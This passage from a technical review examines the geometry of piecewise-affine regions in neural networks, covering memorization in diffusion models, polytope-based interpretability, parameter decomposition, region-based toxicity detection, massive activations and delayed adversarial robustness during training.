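Simple images also have low estimated dimensions, and on CIFAR10 this made some of them look memorized. Dividing each estimate by the image's compressed file size separated the groups slightly better. On Stable Diffusion, simplicity does not explain the memorized images' low estimates, because the comparison set included 251 cartoon pictures that compress to smaller files but had consistently higher estimated dimensions.

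An earlier detection method measures the length of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. It appeared to give the strongest signal, but unlike FLIPD, it requires the image's caption. Ross and colleagues also used both measures to find the words in a prompt that cause copying, then had GPT-4 rephrase them. The two measures worked equally well, and better than choosing words at random. Optimizing a prompt directly for a high estimated dimension sometimes produced chaotic textures, so an image can have a high estimated dimension without being original.

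Researchers disagree about whether reproducing low-dimensional data should count as memorization. Ross and colleagues count it, and they treat duplicated training images as an example because duplicates imply that the data distribution gives a single image positive probability. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) treats duplicates as sampling bias and does not count correctly reproducing low-dimensional data as undesirable memorization.

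### Where the accounts differ

For a GAN, both accounts use the same slope matrix. Ross and colleagues count its singular values above a threshold, while Humayun and colleagues weight each one by its share of their sum. Both groups expect memorized images to lie where the learned surface allows little variation.

When a generator shrinks every direction equally, local scaling falls, but the exact dimension and the local rank stay the same. The output becomes more common without becoming a copy, so low local scaling alone is not evidence of memorization under Ross and colleagues' definition.

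One could test the accounts on Stable Diffusion by removing the duplicates of a memorized photograph and retraining the denoising network while keeping the old decoder. Under Ross and colleagues' account, the model's dimension at that photograph would rise. The decoder's descriptors there cannot change, because they come from the same weights and the same latent vector.

### Learning the surface before the density

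Theoretical work suggests that diffusion models learn where the data lie more easily than how often each kind of example occurs. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, assume that the data lie on a smooth n-dimensional surface in d dimensions. For a point x near the surface and a small noise level σ, they show that the log density of the noisy data is approximately

−D²/(2σ²) + log p − ((d − n)/2) log(2πσ²) + H,

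where D is the distance from x to the surface, p is the data density at the nearest point on it, and H depends on the surface's curvature. At σ = 0.01, moving a distance of 0.1 away from the surface lowers the log density by 50. Making one kind of image twice as common as another changes it by only 0.69.

The score can therefore contain large errors and still lead samples to the surface. Li and colleagues prove that samples concentrate there as σ approaches zero if the error grows more slowly than 1/σ². But if the error stays constant, the samples can follow any smooth distribution on the surface, so recovering the true frequencies requires the error to go to zero. A diffusion model could thus produce realistic images in the wrong proportions.

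The third term explains how FLIPD works. At a point on the surface, a small increase in log σ changes the log density by −(d − n) times that increase, so adding d to this rate of change gives n.

The formula assumes the true data distribution, but training uses finitely many examples. A network flexible enough to match them perfectly would learn a surface made of isolated points and only copy its training data. *Losing dimensions* (2024) reports that the estimated dimension tends to fall smoothly as the training set shrinks, which suggests that models lose directions of variation gradually before they produce exact copies.

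Li and colleagues also propose a method that aims for uniform samples on the surface, the same goal as MaGNET, but without computing any Jacobians. At intermediate correction steps, they multiply the score by a power of σ, which weakens the information about density but still keeps samples near the surface. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they measured how well the images matched the prompt (higher is better) and how similar they were to one another (lower is more diverse):

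| Prompt | Prompt match, standard correction | Prompt match, rescaled score | Similarity, standard correction | Similarity, rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 29.40 | 30.20 | 81.24 | 80.76 |
| Car | 26.30 | 26.62 | 87.20 | 87.14 |
| Architecture | 27.13 | 27.32 | 81.03 | 80.76 |

The improvements are small and come from only three prompts, with settings tuned for each method. Li and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Their theory also assumes a known error in the final distribution and does not follow how errors build up over the denoising steps.

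### Images with known geometry

The true dimension and volume of a set of photographs are unknown, so nobody can check estimates against them. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built image collections that make this check possible. One contains squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. The images of each shape therefore form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. Because the images cover a dense grid of these settings, small differences between neighbouring images give accurate values for the surface's volume and curvature. On mathematical surfaces with known curvature, this method was substantially more accurate than an estimator designed for unstructured data.

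Koulakis and Seibold used the collections to test a VAE and a method that fits flat patches to nearby images. They measured error as the largest distance from a true image to the learned surface. For n training images on a d-dimensional surface, the VAE's error fell at a rate close to n^(−1/d) or slower. In four dimensions, halving the error at that rate takes 16 times as many images.

The paper does not test a diffusion model, and the method works only up to four or five dimensions. The same collections could still be used to test whether FLIPD or local rank gives the correct dimension for a diffusion model when the true dimension is four.

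### Smooth networks and newer models

Stable Diffusion's networks have no exact affine regions, so local scaling and local rank describe only the latent vector where they are computed, and local complexity no longer counts regions.

*Geometric Decoupling* (2026) keeps local scaling but redefines local complexity as the rate at which the direction of greatest stretching rotates between nearby latent vectors. This definition suits smooth networks better, but the two papers' values of local complexity are not comparable. For example, in a piecewise affine generator with a single latent number, the direction cannot rotate, so the new measure is zero even if the function has many bends.

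Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022. The diffusion transformer is closer to many later designs, but Humayun and colleagues used it only to study visual complexity and diversity, not memorization or guidance. Their reward model learned the slopes of one decoder, so a different decoder would need new measurements and a new reward model.

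## Affine regions as units for interpreting a network

Local scaling and local rank each reduce a slope matrix to a single number. The full matrix gives the effect of every input on every output, which makes it attractive for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers look for units of explanation, which are parts simple enough to understand separately that together account for what the network does.

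The argument for using regions as these units has three steps:

1. Within a region, the network computes one affine map, so the slope matrix and the shift account exactly for every output there.
2. A region's activation pattern selects a subnetwork, the neurons that are on, and this subnetwork computes the map.
3. Regions, or groups of similar regions, are therefore the natural units for explaining the network.

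The first two steps are theorems about ReLU networks, but the third does not follow from them. It also requires the network to sort inputs with similar meanings into the same group of regions and apply similar affine maps to them. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether this is true.

### Exact attribution inside a region

An attribution divides an output among the inputs that produced it. In the three-neuron network from the first section, the output at (2, 0.5) is 2x₁ − 2, so x₁ contributes 4, x₂ contributes nothing, and the shift contributes −2. The same slopes apply throughout the region.

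In the subnetwork, x₂ contributes nothing because it reaches the output by two paths that cancel, one through h₁ with weight 1 and one through h₂ with weight −1. In general, each entry of the slope matrix is a sum over all paths through active neurons from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

In interpretability research, a circuit is a subnetwork that does a recognizable job. A region automatically identifies a subnetwork, but that subnetwork may not be small or recognizable, because it includes every active neuron, even those with negligible effects. With three hidden layers of 100 active neurons each, a million paths connect each input to each output.

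*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls each layer highly interpretable within a region because the layer is a single linear transformation there. This is reasonable for a network with a few inputs, but for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, the exact explanation of one score is a list of 150,528 slopes and a shift.

### What the slopes leave out

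The zero slope for x₂ is correct but misleading, because x₂ also helps to determine the region. If x₂ rises from 0.5 to 3, h₂ turns off and the map becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2. The output is then 3, while the old map would still give 2. The slope matrix describes the selected subnetwork, but explaining why it was selected requires the inequalities that define the region, one for each neuron.

The explanation is certain to hold for any change to the input that is shorter than the distance to the nearest wall. At (2, 0.5), the walls of h₁ and h₂ are both 1.06 away and the output neuron's wall is 1 away, so the map is exact for any change shorter than 1. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements showed that this distance is usually much smaller in larger networks.

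Integrated gradients explains the difference in output between an input and a distant baseline by averaging the slopes along the line between them. In a ReLU network, the average has one term for each region the line crosses. From (0, 0) to (2, 0.5), the output stays at 0 for the first half of the line and has slopes (2, 0) for the second half, so the average slopes are (1, 0). Multiplying these by the change in each input gives 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to the output with no shift left over. These values depend on the baseline. If we start from (2, 3), where the output is 3, x₂ accounts for the whole difference of −1.

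*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that local slopes can predict large changes badly. It studies small transformers trained on sequences of matched brackets and measures how the loss changes when one component's activations are replaced with others. For ten components in each of five trained networks, the local gradient mostly predicted changes close to zero, with inconsistent signs. Averaging the gradient over 32 steps gave predictions that matched the measured changes. Calculus guarantees this match, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps, so the failure of the local gradient is the informative result.

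### The polytope lens

The main attempt to use groups of regions as units is Black, Sharkey and colleagues' *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). They call regions polytopes and start from the problems with two simpler units, neurons and directions.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, is active for both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, is active for commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

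A direction is a weighted combination of neurons and often has a clearer meaning than any single neuron. But a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then the feature directions can't all be orthogonal. Suppose a plane contains three feature directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring the second by an inner product gives −½. A ReLU changes this to 0 and removes the interference. When the first and second features are both present with strength 1, measuring either one gives ½ instead of 1, and the interference remains because a ReLU doesn't change positive values.

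The meaning of a direction can also depend on scale. In a linear network without biases, doubling a hidden vector doubles every class score, so the predicted class stays the same. In a ReLU network with biases, the longer vector may turn neurons in later layers on or off, which can change the predicted class. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. A direction therefore has a reliable meaning only over some range of scales, and describing features as directions does not specify that range.

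Black and colleagues propose that region boundaries determine the range. They label each region with a spline code, its activation pattern from a chosen layer onwards. The codes of regions on opposite sides of a boundary normally differ in one entry, so regions with similar codes should have similar affine maps unless some weights are unusually large. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

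### Clusters with one meaning

Black and colleagues first tested whether groups of regions have a single meaning. They collected activation vectors from InceptionV1 and from the feed-forward blocks of GPT2-small, then grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters. Most clusters had one recognizable meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state.

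They also clustered the spline codes of GPT2-small, measuring the distance between two codes by the number of neurons that are on in one and off in the other. This produced clusters for decimal points, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. The codes therefore keep much of the information about meaning, even though they discard the size of every activation.

These clusters are not evidence that features are regions rather than directions, because inputs with similar meanings would also have similar activation vectors if features were directions. In an online discussion with Black and colleagues, a commenter suggested a stricter test, which is to project the examples onto one polysemantic direction and check whether they separate along it into groups with different meanings. The clustering experiments used whole activation vectors, so they did not test this.

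In another experiment, Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data as sums of a few non-negative patterns, to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT2-small. Most of the directions they examined had a single meaning, and they found similar directions in InceptionV1. They conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. This is evidence against a strong version of their hypothesis, that even these directions change meaning from region to region.

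### Boundaries between classes

The second test compared the density of boundaries between images of the same class with the density between images of different classes. Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose states differed between two activation vectors and divided the count by the distance between the vectors. Without this division, pairs of images from different classes would score higher simply because they are farther apart.

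In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew towards the output. This is the best evidence that regions reflect meaning, because the untrained network serves as a control. Still, a classifier has to separate the classes, so some extra boundaries between them are unsurprising. A small average difference also does not show which boundaries separate which features.

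In the third test, Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors up and down. They expected the predicted class to change where a vector crossed many boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original vector and the origin, even in random directions, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled the vectors up, however, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. They consider this prediction only partly supported.

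A region fixes the affine map but not the answer or even the ranking of the classes, so the answer can change without the input crossing a boundary. If we multiply a vector by t without leaving its region, each class score has the form pt + q, where q comes from the map's shift. Suppose two scores are 3t and t + 4. The second is higher at t = 1 and the first is higher at t = 3, although no neuron has switched.

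### The objection from random networks

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the same discussion that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions is not evidence that they are useful for understanding a network. Nanda also argued that using directions does not require the network to be linear. Researchers can find meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear step, then work out how the step turns one set into the other. He cited his own analysis of a network that had learned modular addition as an example.

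Nanda's other objection concerned transformers, which normalize a vector before each block uses it. Rescaling does not change a vector's direction, but it may move the vector into a different polytope. The scaling factor also depends on all the features present, so it would be hard for a network to control. Nanda suggested that training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

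Black and colleagues replied that this seemed reasonable, though they had not studied normalization much. They argued that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, the polytopes are unbounded cones and behave much like directions. They also said that an explanation has to account for the nonlinear steps somewhere.

Many recent language models have no biases in their feed-forward blocks, so the boundaries within each block pass through the origin. Rescaling a block's input then cannot change its activation pattern, which answers the objection about normalization for those blocks. But it also removes one reason for preferring regions, which was that the pattern depends on scale.

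The comparison with an untrained network shows that training changes where the boundaries lie, which partly answers the objection about random weights. It does not show that regions explain the network better than directions do. Whether they do depends on how complicated the nonlinear steps are. An explanation can leave out the individual regions if a short rule describes how directions combine, but it has to keep track of them if each combination of features switches different neurons with different effects.

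### Too many regions to inspect

Even a small block can use more regions than anyone could examine. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* counts the activation patterns of two feed-forward blocks on 220,738 samples and finds 67,313 distinct patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second. At least 70,930 of the second block's patterns must have occurred only once, because each of the others accounts for at least two samples, and an explanation of a pattern that occurred once would apply to a single sample.

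*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* cites a parallel algorithm that can find every region of networks with thousands of neurons, but notes that most modern networks are at least ten times larger. Even with faster enumeration, someone would still have to interpret the regions. Regions are useful as units only in groups, and spline theory does not determine how to group them.

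Counting differences between spline codes is one possible rule, but it treats every neuron as equally important. In the three-neuron network, crossing the wall of h₂ changes one entry of the code whether the output is on or off. The slopes change from (2, 0) to (1, 1) where the output is on, but the map stays zero where it is off. Walker and colleagues' proposal to look for features among region centroids avoids this particular problem, since centroids depend on the slope matrix.

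Clustering is also limited because it puts each input in exactly one group. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day has at least two features, "duck" and "sunny", which a useful description would represent separately. If there are 100 possible features and each input contains five, there are 75,287,520 combinations. Clustering might need a group for each combination, while a description in terms of features needs only the 100 features.

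Black and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters do not break a representation into features. They suggest looking for directions among the spline codes instead, which could allow several features to be present at once. In the discussion, however, they said they expected such directions to interact, so adding them together would not always work.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a common way to find separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation vector as

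f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the directions dᵢ come from a large learned dictionary and only a few of the strengths fᵢ are nonzero for any one input. The same dictionary entry can appear in many combinations, which is the property that clusters of regions lack.

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions are good basic units for a network's concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, separates a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weaker one that covers only some. It reports substantial evidence that some representations are not linear, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. This evidence weakens the case for directions as universal units, but it does not show that regions would work better where directions fail.

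Dictionary directions are not unique either. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that features can split, with several narrower directions replacing one broad one, and that dictionary methods do not yet divide a model into mechanisms in a canonical way. A ReLU network's weights completely determine its tessellation, but researchers still have to choose how to group the regions to interpret the network, so the final units are no more canonical than dictionary directions.

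### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as finding components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Affine regions already divide a network's weights much as parameter decomposition does. In a layer without biases, the matrix DW that acts in a region is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active neuron. Each matrix contains that neuron's row of weights and zeros elsewhere. Each region therefore corresponds to a subset of a fixed list of components, one per neuron. Parameter decomposition also uses rank-one components, but it learns them, so a component can involve many neurons. It can also leave out a component that is active but has no important effect on the output.

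In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of these (2.1%) at each position in a text. The model has attention layers, RMS normalization and GELU activations, so it has no exact affine regions to compare with these pieces.

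The pieces reproduce the model only approximately. The table shows the prediction error on held-out text, along with the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had the same error:

| Weights used | Prediction error | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
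| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most harmful way to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Some of those pieces therefore matter in combination, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such search.

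Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter decomposition method with transcoders, which replace a feed-forward block with a sparse approximation. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition reproduced the model better for a given number of active elements. This advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched, although only the transcoders overfitted to their objective. They report that the pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less often. As a proof of concept, they also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

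For language models, these results make learned components more promising than regions. A component can take part in many different computations, while most activation patterns in the bracket-sequence experiment occurred only once or a few times. However, using components reduces accuracy, and even the best sparse version loses much of what the model gained during training. Regions are still better for small ReLU networks, where they can describe the network exactly and a few inequalities may be enough to explain a decision.

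### Detecting toxic text

Region geometry can be useful even if regions are not units of meaning. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, used it to detect toxic text. They ran each text through a language model and computed seven numbers for the feed-forward block in every layer:

- For each token, they averaged the signs of the neurons' inputs, counting 1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one. A token with 60% of its neurons on scores 0.2. They recorded the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over all the tokens.
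- For each token, they also computed the distance to the nearest boundary, and recorded the minimum, mean and standard deviation.

This gives 224 numbers for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. A small classifier is trained on these numbers, and the language model needs no further training.

In the main test, the harmless texts came from the Pile (a general text collection), a set of questions, and comments labelled non-toxic. The toxic texts were comments labelled toxic and Pile passages with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. The score is the probability, as a percentage, that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

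| Method | Score | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 99.18 | 0.061 s |
| Mistral 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 98.45 | 0.066 s |
| Mistral 7B, first three layers, random forest | 93.73 | 0.006 s |
| Best public toxicity classifier tested | 82.08 | 0.008 s |

The large gap probably overstates the small classifiers' advantage, because they learned from the same mixture of sources as the test texts, while their competitors were ready-made models. A sentence inserted at random also interrupts the passage around it, so a classifier could score well by detecting the interruption. Inserting harmless sentences into other passages would test this.

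A second test, without the inserted sentences, shows that the features contain information about toxicity. On the Jigsaw challenge, a public competition to classify Wikipedia comments, decision trees using the Llama 2 7B features scored 99.88, compared with 98.85 for the leading entry. A linear classifier trained on only 10% of the labels scored an average of 86.30 on a separate split of the data.

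The classifier receives only how many neurons are on and how close the tokens are to a boundary. Averaging the signs discards which neurons are on, so two tokens in completely different regions can have the same features. The results therefore do not show that toxic texts occupy particular regions. It would be useful to compare these features with equally simple statistics that ignore boundaries, such as the average size of the activations.

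Balestriero and colleagues also describe their affine formula as exact for these models, but Llama 2 and Mistral use gated units, which are not piecewise affine. The features are still well defined because each neuron's input has a sign and a distance from zero. They are useful measurements, but they don't explain how the model represents toxicity. Balestriero and colleagues note that such heavy averaging suits broad tasks but would not be enough for language modelling.

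### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues come closer to explaining a mechanism. They study massive activations, a handful of entries in a network's hidden vectors that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These entries usually appear in early layers, and skip connections carry them through the network. The researchers argue that massive activations lower local complexity by moving hidden vectors away from region boundaries.

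The distance from a hidden vector x to a neuron's boundary is |w · x + b|/‖w‖. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the vector (0, 5) is at distance 4 from the boundary and (100, 5) is at distance 64. A large first entry therefore puts the vector far inside a region, where small changes do not switch the neuron.

This works only if the neuron gives enough weight to the massive entry. If w is (0, 1), the distance is 5 in both cases. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore assume that the other entries together have a length below η|xₖ|, where xₖ is the massive entry and η is between 0 and 1. They also assume that every neuron's weight on that entry is larger than η times the length of its other weights. They then prove that x is farther than δ from a neuron's boundary whenever

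|xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|)/(|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖),

where w₋ₖ is w without its k-th entry. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0, η = 0.1 and δ = 5, a massive entry above 9.6 is enough.

In a whole network with skip connections, a small change can grow from layer to layer, so the theorem requires a larger distance. If no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of α, the required distance grows by a factor of 1 + α per layer. The assumption about the weights must also hold for every neuron, so it fails if even one neuron has zero weight on the massive entry.

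The theorem does not cover attention or normalization, so it does not apply to transformers. Normalization divides a vector by its size, which prevents a massive entry from moving the vector arbitrarily far from a boundary. A massive entry could still have a similar effect in a transformer, because it makes the divisor large, which shrinks small changes in the other entries.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the effect by setting the largest entries to zero in three trained models: a small vision transformer, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M. They then made small adversarial changes to the vision transformer's input and the language models' token vectors, and recorded how many predictions stayed the same.

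| Model | Entries set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Vision transformer | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Vision transformer | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
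| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

SplineCam could also count regions exactly in a smaller ReLU network with skip connections, trained on MNIST. Setting the dominant entry to zero before the last layer raised the number of regions in the chosen slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

These are interventions, so they show that removing massive activations raises local complexity and makes predictions less stable. The higher local complexity may not cause the instability, though, because removing the largest entries also damages the models in other ways, as the loss of accuracy shows. Zeroing random entries is a weak control because those entries are usually much smaller, so zeroing them barely changes the vector. A better control would be a different change that reduces accuracy by the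 same amount.

Earlier work by Sun and colleagues, which the study cites, suggests another interpretation, that massive activations act largely as constant biases on which the rest of the model depends. Setting them to zero badly harms a language model, while replacing them with their average values makes almost no difference. This is compatible with the activations moving vectors away from boundaries, but it also means that removing them puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

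The evidence from training is correlational. Across training checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness to attacks rose. Fahradyan and colleagues claim that massive activations cause the boundaries to move away from the data, but they claim only a correlation with robustness. The distance calculation supports a causal mechanism in ReLU networks with skip connections, but the measurement of local complexity in language models is only approximate. The study also does not explain why training produces a few enormous activations instead of many moderately large ones.

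## Regions during training: three phases and delayed robustness

Fahradyan and colleagues set out to explain a pattern that Humayun and colleagues reported two years earlier in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. When training continued long after a network had fitted its data, region boundaries moved away from the data and the network became more robust to adversarial examples.

### Grokking and adversarial examples

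Grokking is generalization that appears long after the training error has reached nearly zero. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third number. The transformers soon got every training example right but failed on new ones until much later. Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on MNIST by starting training with unusually large weights.

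Humayun and colleagues suspected that ordinary training also leads to grokking, but on examples harder than the usual test set. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Their main attack, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Each pixel must stay within ε of its original value. They set ε between 0.03 and 0.20 and used 10 steps, or 100 for MNIST. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

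They repeated the attack on the test images throughout training, each time against the current network. Adversarial accuracy is the share of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. Delayed robustness is a rise in adversarial accuracy long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off. Earlier research had given little reason to expect this, since some studies had found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

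### Three phases

The most detailed experiment trained a fully connected ReLU network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 200 digits per step, or about 20,000 passes through the data. Adversarial accuracy began to rise after roughly 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes. Hanin and Rolnick, who saw little change in the number of regions, had stopped training after 20 passes.

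Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity, their count of the neurons whose boundaries cut a small neighbourhood of a point. It went through three phases:

1. In the first descent, local complexity falls soon after training begins.
2. In the ascent, it rises around both training and test points, generally until the network has fitted the training set. In the MNIST networks it rises more sharply around the training digits than around the test digits.
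3. In the second descent, it falls around training and test points alike. In the MNIST network, this phase also began after about 10,000 steps.

During the second descent, local complexity also fell around random points, so the region boundaries had not just spread out into the rest of the input space. To find them, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to compute the exact regions on a plane through three training digits. The region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the digits. The researchers call this movement region migration.

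A similar network started with larger weights. After 95,381 training steps, two windows near its decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

Humayun and colleagues report on their project page that deeper layers take a larger part in the migration. A deeper neuron's boundary can fold, so it can stay close to a curved decision boundary over a longer distance than a first-layer neuron's boundary, which is flat.

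### From digits to text

The same pattern appeared in larger image classifiers without batch normalization. A ResNet18 on CIFAR10 began to gain robustness after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps its adversarial accuracy nearly matched its test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues also saw delayed robustness in convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 and in a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

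The text experiment used a 12-layer GPT model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Characters can't change by a small amount, so the attack altered the vectors that represent them. Late in training, the model became robust to changes of 0.03. Local complexity in its feed-forward blocks was very high near the data after 197 steps. After 372,759 steps, the remaining boundaries on the same kind of slice lay mostly away from the data, especially in the deeper blocks.

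In this model, by contrast, the second descent began before test accuracy had peaked, so region migration can begin before a network has finished generalizing.

Two more experiments connect region migration with grokking in its original sense. In a transformer that learned modular addition, local complexity in the feed-forward layers fell as test accuracy rose. These layers use GELU, so they have no exact regions. Humayun and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on MNIST after multiplying its initial weights by eight, following Liu and colleagues. Accuracy on the ordinary and altered test digits rose late. Robustness then rose and fell repeatedly, and at each peak the region boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary.

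### What hastens or delays the last phase

Humayun and colleagues varied the network and the training one factor at a time:

| Change | Network and data | Robustness arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | GPT, Shakespeare | earlier |
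| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 digits | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Randomly labelled digits from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Batch normalization added | ResNet18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR10 | much later or not at all |

"Earlier" here means after fewer steps, which doesn't always mean less training. A step with 512 images processes eight times as many as a step with 64, so a network trained with the larger batch will have processed more images when it becomes robust, unless it needs at most an eighth of the steps. Larger networks also need more computation per step.

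Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must memorize them. Training with more random labels lengthened the ascent and delayed the migration. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that memorization increases the number of regions, since a network that is still separating arbitrary labels needs region boundaries near its training points.

The effect of weight decay is unclear. The summary table in the 2024 paper lists a delay, but the main text reports that weight decay can either delay or hasten migration, depending on its strength. In the appendix, stronger weight decay delays the second descent or removes it. The text attributes these results to a convolutional network on CIFAR10, but the figure it cites is captioned as a fully connected network on MNIST.

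Fahradyan and colleagues thought that weight decay delays robustness, and set it to zero for most of their networks. They contrast this with a claim by Liu and colleagues that weight decay speeds up grokking, or delayed generalization. If both are right, weight decay makes generalization arrive sooner and robustness arrive later, which would be hard to explain if one process produced both.

### How general is "always"?

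The title's "always" is too strong for neural networks in general. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to the convolutional network for CIFAR10, the network did not become robust to the altered images. They write that networks that perform well "nearly universally" use batch normalization, so the image classifiers that showed delayed robustness were unusual in not using it.

The paper attributes the exception to batch normalization, which keeps pulling boundaries towards the training data. Local complexity had no first descent in this network and rose to a higher level than before. It eventually fell, but less than in the network without batch normalization. This is also a problem for the narrower claim that a rise and later fall in local complexity always results in delayed generalization or robustness, which would need at least the condition that the fall is large enough.

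A ResNet18 with batch normalization, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, showed no migration, and local complexity around its test images kept rising. Humayun and colleagues did not report a matching run without batch normalization, so the experiment can't show whether batch normalization, the much larger dataset or the length of training prevented the migration.

The first descent is even less general. It disappears when the initial weights are multiplied by eight, and in narrow networks it is too small to see because local complexity starts low. Only the ascent appeared in every setting tested. All the paper's evidence for migration comes from networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and the paper leaves plain stochastic gradient descent to future work.

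### Stronger attacks

Projected gradient descent can overestimate robustness. It searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient, so if a network is very flat around the data, it may miss adversarial examples that exist within the allowed perturbation. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern here because region migration seems to produce such networks.

Fahradyan and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. One of them, Square Attack, searches at random and doesn't need gradients, though they used it only on images. They state that the 2024 experiments used only projected gradient descent, but the 2024 paper's appendix includes one AutoAttack test, in which robustness rose during delayed generalization.

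The late rise in robustness survived the stronger attacks in every kind of network they trained:

| Network | Data | Largest change (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with skip connections | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | CIFAR10 | 0.0025 |
| Small vision transformers | CIFAR10 and Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01 |

The vision transformers and the GPT model kept their layer normalization, so normalization of that kind does not prevent delayed robustness.

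The attacks on photographs were very small, though. A change of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level out of 255 and a twelfth of the smallest change in the 2024 experiments. The new results support the claim that robustness rises late, but they don't confirm that a ResNet18 can become nearly as accurate on altered images as on ordinary ones when each pixel may change by 0.03.

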